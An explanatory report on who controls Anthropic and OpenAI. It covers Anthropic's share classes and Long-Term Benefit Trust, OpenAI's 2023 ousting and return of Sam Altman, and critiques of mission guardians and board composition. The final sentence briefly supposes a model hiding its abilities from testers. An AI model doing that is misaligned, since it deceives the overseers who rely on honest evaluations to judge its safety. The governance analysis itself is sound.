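| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share on general matters; 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
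| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a share class called Class N, but its holders elect the whole board at OpenAI and no directors at Anthropic.

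Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, confirms the main terms from the final prospectus. Four of the seven board seats belong to the trust, though one of the four needs an extra approval. The other three are filled by the general vote, and the founders can fill them alone because the single Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote.

The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their vote. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. These figures imply that the founders together own roughly a tenth of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%, one of the smallest for a founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades.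 Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing a say over the Class F share.

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owns 13.4%, more than all the founders combined, but neither has a general vote. They and other suppliers do have contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on financing. Zinner rightly distinguishes these contractual rights from votes, and notes that their existence doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

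Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and so exempts it from some of the usual rules, including the requirement that a majority of directors be independent. Anthropic may still have such a majority, but that depends mainly on whom the trust appoints.

### When the founders' control ends

The founders can use the Class F share only if a majority of those still in the founders' company agree. Otherwise, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, so the public in effect decides. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) names the seven founders as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

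The Class F share disappears once the number of founders still at Anthropic has been below three for 90 days. Until then, its voting power doesn't shrink as founders leave. If only three remained, two of them could direct 50.1% of the general vote, and those two could be the Amodei siblings.

After the share lapses, Class A holders would elect the three general directors and decide ordinary shareholder votes. The trust would keep its four seats because Class T stock has no expiry date. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards. This seems right about the board, though public investors would by then have real influence through the minority of directors they elect and through ordinary shareholder votes.

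### The seat the trust does not fully control

The extra approval required for one of the trust's four seats may be the most important term in the arrangement. According to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on reporting by TechCrunch, one of the four is a "designated" director. When the trust chooses this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee of Anthropic's board can refuse approval and send the question to an employee vote.

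The trust can therefore fill only three seats as it chooses, the same number as the founders. The designated director has the deciding vote when the two groups are split. If the trust and the board's committee disagree about who that director should be, the staff decide.

A reasonable argument for this check is that, without it, a few trustees whom no shareholder or employee elected could quickly take over a very valuable company. Employees know the work, and many joined Anthropic because they cared about safety, so they might well support the trust against careless executives. But they also work for those executives, and those who own stock could lose money from a long delay. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

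### How the trust can be changed

Accounts of how stockholders could override the trust have differed from the start. In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It said the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, but did not publish the figures.

Parts of the company's charter later became public. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a clause that requires either 85% of the general voting stock or separate majorities of several groups, including half of the earliest preferred stock and three quarters of the other voting preferred stock. (Preferred stock is the kind that investors in private companies usually buy.) Some readers took these figures as the thresholds for overriding the trust.

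The charter probably did not work that way. According to another version of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the charter kept Class T stock in existence until the trust agreed to convert it, and barred Anthropic from taking away the holder's powers in the meantime. loops similarly concluded that, under the charter in force in October 2026, conversion needed the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes. If so, the charter gave shareholders no way to override the trustees, and the override that Anthropic had described must have been in the trust agreement, which was still private. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also reported shortly before the filing that the trust's terms had not been disclosed.

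The old percentages come from the private company's charter, and the flotation brought new terms. Mowshowitz reads the preliminary prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker says changing the structure would be very difficult because several parties would have to agree. The accounts are compatible, since founders and employees vote separately and might disagree.

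If Mowshowitz is right, the people who could override the trust are mostly inside the company. That should reassure anyone who mainly worried that investors would abolish the trust to protect their profits. Amazon and Google could not have done so even before the company went public, because they held no voting shares. Insider control is less reassuring in a dispute over a release, when the trustees would probably be trying to restrain the founders and employees.

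### If the trust wanted to stop a release

If Anthropic's executives were about to release a model that most of the trustees considered dangerous, the trustees could object but could not order the company to wait. They usually hear about such decisions afterwards. Popular AI points out that the preliminary prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over strategy and day-to-day management.

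The one exception is a Risk Report that relies heavily on the risk from rivals' models, because the trustees must approve it and could refuse. Bilanz also says the trust can block important company decisions, but a general veto over releases would be hard to reconcile with the prospectus.

Without that exception, the trustees have to work through the board. They could ask the directors they appointed to call a meeting and vote to delay the model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on such a question. A board can still give its chief executive an order, and with all seven seats filled, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three to give one.

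If one of those four seats were vacant, the vote could be 3 to 3. A motion to delay would then fail unless the tie was broken, and the October charter gave the tie-breaking vote to the chief executive, whose own release was in dispute. The trustees would therefore want to fill any vacancy before the vote.

One of the trust's own directors might also disagree with it. The trust cannot dictate how a director votes, but it can replace one who refuses to vote as it wants. It can do this alone for three of its seats. If the dissenter is the designated director, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the removal, and the employees then vote on it. If the employees keep the director, the trust loses by 4 votes to 3 and the release goes ahead.

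If the trustees do gather four votes, the board can order the executives to stop, and it can dismiss the chief executive if he refuses. The founders cannot reverse this with the Class F share, which elects only three directors. They could try to persuade the employees to join them in overruling the trust, but threatening to leave might be more effective.

All of this takes time. An employee vote could last days or weeks, while executives can release a model in minutes. Anthropic can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo what people have already done with it. This makes the trust better placed to prevent the next dangerous release than the current one. Its best chance is probably much earlier, when it chooses directors who will insist on hearing about hard cases before the executives decide them.

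### Is the trust weak, or answerable to nobody?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the best-known criticism of the trust, objected that Anthropic had asked people to rely on a body whose rules it had not published. Stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. The post also highlighted the lawyers' statement that the trust could be enforced in court by the company and by groups of stockholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough.

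Anthropic defended the override as a precaution. It considered the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes in the design, with a higher bar for using the override as the stakes rose. The lawyers give a similar reason for letting stockholders enforce the trust. A trust that serves a purpose has no individual beneficiaries to sue trustees who neglect that purpose, so someone else needs the right to sue. They argue that such a lawsuit would hold the trustees to the trust's purpose without letting stockholders change it.

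These are sensible answers to the charge that the trust was a sham, and later events partly support them. The trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board and has appointed directors, but mostly when the company had no obvious reason to object. The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or forced management to change a release, so outsiders can't tell how it would behave in a serious dispute.

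Critics also object to the way the trust chooses its own members. Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. With four trustees in office, three can choose the fifth. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

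Anthropic replies that the trustees have no financial interest in the company, which frees them to weigh the public's interests against the stockholders'. Self-selection also leaves the trust better able to resist the founders and investors than it would be if they chose the trustees. But trustees with no financial interest can still defer to executives they like and depend on for information. Because the trustees choose their own successors, a deferential group could remain deferential for a long time.

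Mowshowitz instead complains that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Others fear that such bodies are too strong. Jesse Fried, a legal scholar interviewed by Fortune (2026), objects to mission guardians whom nobody can easily remove. The employee vote and the override partly address Fried's objection by making the trust easier to block, which is what the other critics feared.

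### Founder control at Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has enough votes to elect or remove every director on his own. In 2025 he held about 13% of the company's stock but about 61% of the votes, because he owns shares that carry ten votes each. Meta's independent directors can advise him and outvote him in board meetings, but they remain on the board only with his support.

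Elon Musk has a similar position at xAI, which makes the Grok models. His rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026, and he has long controlled a majority of SpaceX's votes. xAI's history also shows that a stated purpose can mean little when nobody else has power over the board seats. xAI registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation with a public purpose. It had given up that status by May 2024, and no trust or foundation was in a position to object.

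A controlling founder can be good for safety. If Zuckerberg became convinced that a model was dangerous, he could cancel it even if investors objected, which few chief executives could do without risking their jobs. The danger is that nobody can overrule him if he is wrong. Anthropic's founders also hold a majority of the general vote, but that vote fills only three of seven board seats, and their majority ends when most of them have left.

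### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind has no outside shareholders and no independent board that could dismiss its leaders. It is part of Google, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet. Alphabet's directors can replace Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can replace the directors because their ten-vote shares give them a narrow majority of the votes.

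DeepMind's founders sold their London laboratory to Google in 2014 and then spent years negotiating for more autonomy. They proposed a legal structure like a nonprofit's, with independent oversight, and argued that a single company should not control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to the plan. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

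Timing may explain much of the difference between DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic's founders set up the trust while the company was still private and they could offer investors shares on those terms. They also sought voting control for themselves before the flotation, asking shareholders in September 2026 to approve the special founder stock, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. DeepMind's founders were negotiating with a parent company that already owned all the shares and had no need to give up any control.

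## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive

In 2023, OpenAI had a board that could overrule the company's owners, which DeepMind's founders never got. Its directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on November 17, and by November 21 they had agreed to take him back.

On paper, few boards had more freedom to act than OpenAI's did at the time. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors. Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion, but had no seat on the board. OpenAI had warned its investors in writing that they could lose all their money and that its mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit.

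### Five days in November

The board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the board's chair, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the request of the three independent directors, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to those directors, in a disappearing email. In sworn testimony reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he explained that Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear if he had learned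 of them.

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three independent directors removed Altman by four votes out of six. They told him at noon on a video call that did not include Brockman. In its public statement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but it gave no examples. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay at the company, and he resigned the same day.

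Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning of the dismissal. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) recounts that Microsoft publicly affirmed its partnership with OpenAI while privately pressing for Altman's return, and that the investment firm Thrive Capital led a similar campaign among other investors. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman. Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. The remaining directors also met with Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership.

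On Sunday the board stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

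The employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for outside investors to buy some of their shares. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, investors began pulling out after the dismissal and considered valuing the company's stock at zero. After Altman returned, a sale went through in February 2024 that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

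The board agreed to rehire Altman on November 21. Altman and Bret Taylor set out the terms in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Taylor became chair, the economist Larry Summers took the third seat, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. As concessions to the departing directors, neither Altman nor Brockman regained a board seat at first, and the new board promised an independent review. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when it also added three new directors.

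### Why the board acted and why it lost

Safety concerns and a loss of trust are competing explanations of why the directors dismissed Altman. Poor preparation mostly explains why the dismissal failed.

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the promised review, examining more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

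Taylor and Summers, who got their seats because the old board was defeated, had commissioned the review. OpenAI did not release the full report, so outsiders can't check how the firm separated questions of trust from questions of safety. But the findings are more favorable to the old directors than a whitewash would have been. Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old directors acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

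The former directors also talk mostly about trust. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (CBS News). McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace Altman, said that he told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman responded in his testimony that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

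At a company like OpenAI, though, a board's trust in its chief executive is hard to separate from safety. Directors whose job is to prevent dangerous releases depend on the chief executive to tell them what the company is releasing. McCauley connected the two when she testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

One dispute about Altman's honesty concerned a safety procedure. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department saw no need for the company's internal safety board to review a new model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo. She said this was untrue, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, which relays The Verge's account. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert, said that a board could not accept such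 conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He assumed that the lawyers could prove their version of events. Sutskever said in his deposition that he didn't know whether the safety board had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo or whether Altman had opposed a review.

The directors plausibly believed they could not oversee a potentially dangerous technology if they doubted what the chief executive told them. There is little evidence that they were trying to stop a particular dangerous model. Their doubts about him were a kind of safety concern, but one much harder to explain to 770 employees than a failed test would have been.

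The evidence that the board prepared poorly is stronger. WilmerHale found that the board rushed and did not give important partners advance notice, conduct a full inquiry or let Altman respond. The directors expected his removal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters".

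His memo had weaknesses too. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and he hadn't checked several of her claims with the people involved. He said in his deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The board had based much of its case on evidence from Murati, who was asking for Altman's return three days after the dismissal.

The directors had a reason for secrecy. If Altman had known about the vote in advance, he could have rallied staff and investors. Toner's seat may also have been at risk. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and Sutskever testified that he had discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. Without her, the majority against Altman would have shrunk from 4–2 to 3–2. The board could still have checked its evidence quietly and prepared a fuller explanation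 for when the secrecy ended, but it seems to have done neither.

### What the 2026 trial decided

Much of this testimony comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose to enrich themselves. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit $150 billion and both men to be removed from their posts.

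On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict as the court's own, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had three years to bring his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury believed he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, as Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reported, but he did not sue until 2024. His lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested that a factual finding with so much evidence behind it would be difficult to overturn, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

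OpenAI won because the lawsuit was filed after the deadline. The court did not decide whether the company had betrayed its mission, and nobody had asked it to decide whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

The testimony is still useful, because the witnesses spoke under oath and had different interests. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats and might want to justify themselves. Sutskever and Murati had both founded competing companies, but Sutskever also owned about $7 billion of OpenAI stock and stood to lose if he damaged the company. All four complained about Altman's honesty, which makes it likely that the board's stated reason was sincere, even if some of the incidents behind it were misunderstandings.

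### How a board with full legal power can lose

Altman said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him, but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure of its own kind. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* also reported his clarification that the outgoing directors had dismissed him, rehired him and appointed the new board. Those directors kept their legal power and used it to reverse their decision and leave.

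They did so because a board controls a legal entity, while an AI company also needs skilled people, computing power and money. OpenAI's researchers could easily find other jobs. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers, and Altman had once told an interviewer that the company's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off. Investors could withdraw from the share sale.

Each of these groups would have had less leverage alone. Researchers can't train a large model without computers, and Microsoft's computers would have been less useful without the researchers. Microsoft's offer brought the people, computing power and money together outside the board's reach. It also made the employees' threat more credible. An engineer who resigned alone would have given up a job and possibly valuable shares, but one who left with 700 colleagues for a guaranteed position would have risked much less.

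Even a director who cared only about the mission then had a reason to give in. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have done much the same research at a company OpenAI's directors could not govern. Holding out would have made the world safer only if the move slowed the research or if Microsoft supervised it more carefully. Toner's remark about destroying the company is much more persuasive if dangerous work would have stopped with the company than if it would have continued elsewhere. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve the mission, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

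Nobody knows how many employees would have left. Signing the letter did not oblige anyone to leave, and Altman told staff after his return that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. If the board had held out for another week, it might have found that many preferred to stay, or it might have been left with no staff. The directors had to choose without knowing which would happen.

A board's leverage also depends on the evidence it can show people. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it needed employees' support to make the dismissal last. Employees who had heard only that he was "not consistently candid" had little reason to risk their jobs and savings for the directors. Proof that he had concealed a serious danger might at least have divided the staff.

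### Fried and Reiter's case against mission guardians

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School see the episode as a warning about the board's design. They use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a social mission. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may take drastic action that harms both investors and the mission, because investors can't replace them and nobody can tie their pay to how well they serve a goal as vague as benefiting humanity. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream maker. The more common complaint is that guardians do too little, because the company needs money and they eventually give way.

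When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to keep an independent board to protect the brand's progressive social mission. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. For two decades the two sides mostly settled their disputes in private. According to the board, its objection in 2008 persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont.

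In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided, against Unilever's wishes, not to renew the licence of the company that made and sold the ice cream in Israel, because the board objected to sales in the West Bank. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, although the company also published disappointing results around then. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and in the West Bank, where the board had wanted sales to end.

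Fried and Reiter find that OpenAI's board failed to protect either investors or safety. Dismissing Altman put the investors' whole stake at risk, and he soon got his job back. Most of the directors lost their seats, and Sutskever and Murati later left to found competitors. If the board was trying to make OpenAI safer, it may have made it less safe.

| Company | What the guardians controlled | Could investors remove them? | Outcome |
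|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | The social mission and the brand's integrity | No, until a new owner imposed term limits | Public conflict from 2021; sales in Israel became permanent |
| OpenAI in 2023 | The whole company | No | Altman returned and most of the directors left |
| Anthropic before its flotation | The appointment of most directors | Yes, with a large enough majority | No public conflict |

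They are not very reassured by the success of companies that a trust or foundation controls, such as the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Hershey's trust uses its income to support a school, and Novo Nordisk's foundation funds medical research, so both want their company to make money. But OpenAI's mission could require it to give up profit.

The comparison with Ben & Jerry's is useful but imperfect. The ice cream company's board got into trouble over a political dispute that had little to do with its product, whereas an AI company's safety mission concerns the product. Fried served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the Ben & Jerry's disputes.

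OpenAI's guardians certainly endangered investors, but it is less clear that they harmed them, because three months later the company was worth far more than before the dismissal. It is also unclear whether the dismissal caused the later departures. Fried and Reiter say only that it may well have caused or hastened them, and they acknowledge that the directors might have had motives unrelated to safety.

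In both cases, the guardians failed because someone else could undo their decisions. Unilever could transfer the Israeli business over the board's objection, and OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave. Since the guardians had enough authority to start a conflict but not enough to win it, one could conclude that they should have had less power, as Fried and Reiter are inclined to do, or that they needed more.

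### The amoral drift argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* comes closer to the second conclusion. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies abandon their social commitments under market pressure. In their example, a bidder offers to buy a clean company and raise its profits by polluting. Each shareholder has so few votes that they feel little responsibility for the pollution, so even those who dislike it sell. The directors expect this, so they start polluting before a bid arrives to keep control.

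OpenAI and Anthropic both used the standard defence of limiting shareholders' power. The chapter argues that they were guarding against the wrong people. Start-ups are short of cash, so they pay scarce researchers, and sometimes suppliers, partly in shares. An employee on a fixed salary has reason to prefer caution, because they gain little if a risk succeeds and may lose their job if it fails. A large shareholding makes the risk more attractive. OpenAI had protected its board from ordinary investors, but not from employees and suppliers with large shareholdings, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders".

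The chapter discusses linking employees' shares to safety results, but safety is hard to measure, and whoever measured it would control everyone's pay. Shares also typically vest within about three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. Another proposal is a low-interest loan that converts into stock if the company abandons its mission, which would dilute the existing owners' stakes. A start-up could then pay people in cash instead of shares, but few lenders would accept a low return for the sake of the mission. The chapter concludes that citizens who take the dangers seriously should not rely on private companies' arrangements to address them.

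Its account of what moved OpenAI's employees is explicitly speculative. The share sale gave them a financial motive, but they may also have admired Altman, resented the unexplained dismissal or believed that the mission would suffer without him. Sutskever signed the letter, and when a lawyer asked whether he had worried about losing his stock that weekend, he said no. He is only one witness and not a typical employee, but his answer shows that someone could join the revolt without fearing for their shares.

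The two arguments also depend on whether the board was right about Altman. If he was impossible to oversee, employees and Microsoft defeated a legitimate attempt to protect the mission. If the directors misjudged him, the revolt corrected a serious mistake. WilmerHale found that the board could dismiss him but did not have to, which is consistent with either view.

### Can so few cases condemn the design?

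Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have had both profit-seeking investors and guardians of a mission that might sharply conflict with profit. Investors had no way to remove the guardians at two of the three, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, points out that the sample is small.

Guardians' failures are also easier to see than their successes. If a guardian quietly persuades an executive to drop a bad idea, outsiders may never hear of it, as they might never have heard of the Vermont factory. And OpenAI's failure had at least one cause that a better-prepared board could have avoided. The episode is good evidence that guardians can fail badly, but it provides little evidence of how often they do.

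Fried and Reiter accept part of this. They say guardians might work well for decades, and they doubt OpenAI will have another such crisis soon, partly because its new directors were presumably chosen to behave differently. But they worry about successors whom nobody can foresee. They expect few other companies to adopt guardians whom investors can't remove. According to Gioino, neither Sutskever nor Murati did so when founding a company.

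They prefer Anthropic's arrangement as it stood in May 2026 because of its stockholder override, which they call a "kill switch". They think the threat of an override should discourage trustees from acting unreasonably, and that investors would be unlikely to use it when humanity was truly in danger, partly for fear of public criticism or government intervention. OpenAI's investors have a much weaker power. Holders of two-thirds of the shares not owned by the Foundation can remove up to a third of the company's directors in a year, but the Foundation can immediately choose the replacements.

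An investor override may defeat the purpose of having guardians. Guardians matter most when a danger is uncertain, caution is expensive and most of the harm would fall on people who don't own the company. Investors are also most likely to object in those cases. A high voting threshold would probably protect trustees who cost investors a little, since few stockholders would organise a revolt over a short delay. It would protect them less if they wanted to abandon a whole line of products. Fried and Reiter concede that the override makes it harder for guardians to achieve their mission.

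An override also corrects only excessive caution, because investors have little reason to remove trustees who allow something dangerous but profitable. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* makes the same objection to letting Anthropic's stockholders sue the trustees.

Fried and Reiter wrote before Anthropic's public listing changed the terms. If Mowshowitz is right about the new terms, Anthropic's founders and employees now hold the override, and they are much like the people who forced OpenAI's board to take Altman back.

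## Directors' backgrounds and diversity, and whether they matter

Since 2023, OpenAI has replaced most of its directors, and Anthropic has replaced most of the people who oversaw it, though without a public conflict. At both companies, people who had run banks, large companies and government agencies replaced people known for their work on AI risk. Such people clearly improve a company's standing with investors and officials, but it is harder to show that they make different safety decisions.

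### OpenAI's boards since 2023

Two of the six directors OpenAI had before November 2023 worked mainly on AI and its risks. Ilya Sutskever was helping to lead a research team on controlling future AI systems, and Helen Toner studied AI policy. Tasha McCauley ran a technology company but also helped oversee a charity in effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI a possible cause of catastrophe. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, described the board's experience as almost entirely about the risks of new technology, which it thought made sense for a research nonprofit. But the directors seemed oblivious to what employees and investors wanted, and their expertise in AI risk had not taught them how dangerous it was to alienate their own staff.

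The board was narrow partly because OpenAI had not filled its vacancies. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, including Will Hurd, a former congressman and intelligence officer, and the investor Reid Hoffman. Either might have warned the others how Microsoft and the staff would react.

After the crisis, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined Adam D'Angelo on the board. Fortune (2023) described the new board as more favourable to Sam Altman. None of the three directors had made a career in AI safety.

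The board then grew. In March 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a cancer doctor who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI cited their experience with global organisations and complex regulation. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined in June and also took a seat on the new Safety and Security Committee (SSC), as Fortune (2024) reported. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, followed in August. Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose firm invests in infrastructure, joined next, in January 2025. OpenAI (2025) emphasised his knowledge of infrastructure and finance, which suited a company that needed enormous data centres.

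Simo later left the board to become an OpenAI executive. Summers resigned in November 2025, after Congress released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. By then OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight directors at the Foundation. In July 2026 the Foundation appointed David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, bringing the total to ten. Paul Christiano became the eleventh director in September.

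### Anthropic's directors and trustees

Anthropic's board in 2023 consisted of Dario and Daniela Amodei, the venture capitalist Yasmin Razavi and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser left in 2024. The directors the trust has chosen since then have all been executives. Before Narasimhan, it chose Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data company Confluent; Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; and Chris Liddell, who was finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors before serving in Donald Trump's first White House. Kreps was no longer on the list of directors that loops compiled in October 2026.

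The trust's membership changed similarly. Christiano was the only AI safety researcher among its first five members. Matheny had worked in American intelligence research before RAND. Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson came from global health and effective altruism. Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. The other newcomers have been Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs.

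The table sorts all these people by the work that has taken up most of their careers.

| | AI safety and research | Technology business | Finance | Government and security | Health or philanthropy | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before the dismissal in November 2023 | Sutskever, Toner | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, McCauley | | | | |
| OpenAI, late November 2023 | | D'Angelo, Taylor | | Summers | | |
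| OpenAI Foundation, late 2026 | Christiano, Kolter | Altman, D'Angelo, Taylor | Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince | Nakasone | Desmond-Hellmann | Seligman (law) |
| Anthropic's directors, 2023 | Dario Amodei, Muehlhauser | Daniela Amodei | Razavi | | | |
| Anthropic's directors, October 2026 | Dario Amodei | Daniela Amodei, Hastings | Liddell, Razavi | | Narasimhan | |
| The trust's first members, 2023 | Christiano | | | Matheny | Bahl, Robinson, Shah | |
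| The trust's later appointees | | | | Bernanke, Cuéllar, Fontaine | | Stubbs (physics) |

Some of these placements are debatable. Liddell could go under government, and Bernanke under finance. McCauley's category also leaves out her interest in AI risk, which probably influenced her conduct as a director more than her company did.

### What the new names bring

The clearest change is that boards have added people whom investors, regulators and large customers already trust. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) described Vélez and Vince as adding "Wall Street pedigree" before a possible stock market listing in 2027. Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, said their experience would be invaluable as the company served more businesses and people. When Christiano joined two months later, Taylor instead spoke about stronger oversight.

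Anthropic's descriptions of its trust have changed too. It originally listed AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but when Bernanke joined, it described their collective experience as spanning global health, national security, law, policy and economics, and didn't mention AI safety. That supports Mowshowitz's complaint that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance. Bernanke's expertise is relevant to another part of the mission, because Anthropic expects AI to disrupt employment and wants his advice on its economic research. But as a former central banker, he would have to rely on others to judge whether a model was hiding its abilities from testers.

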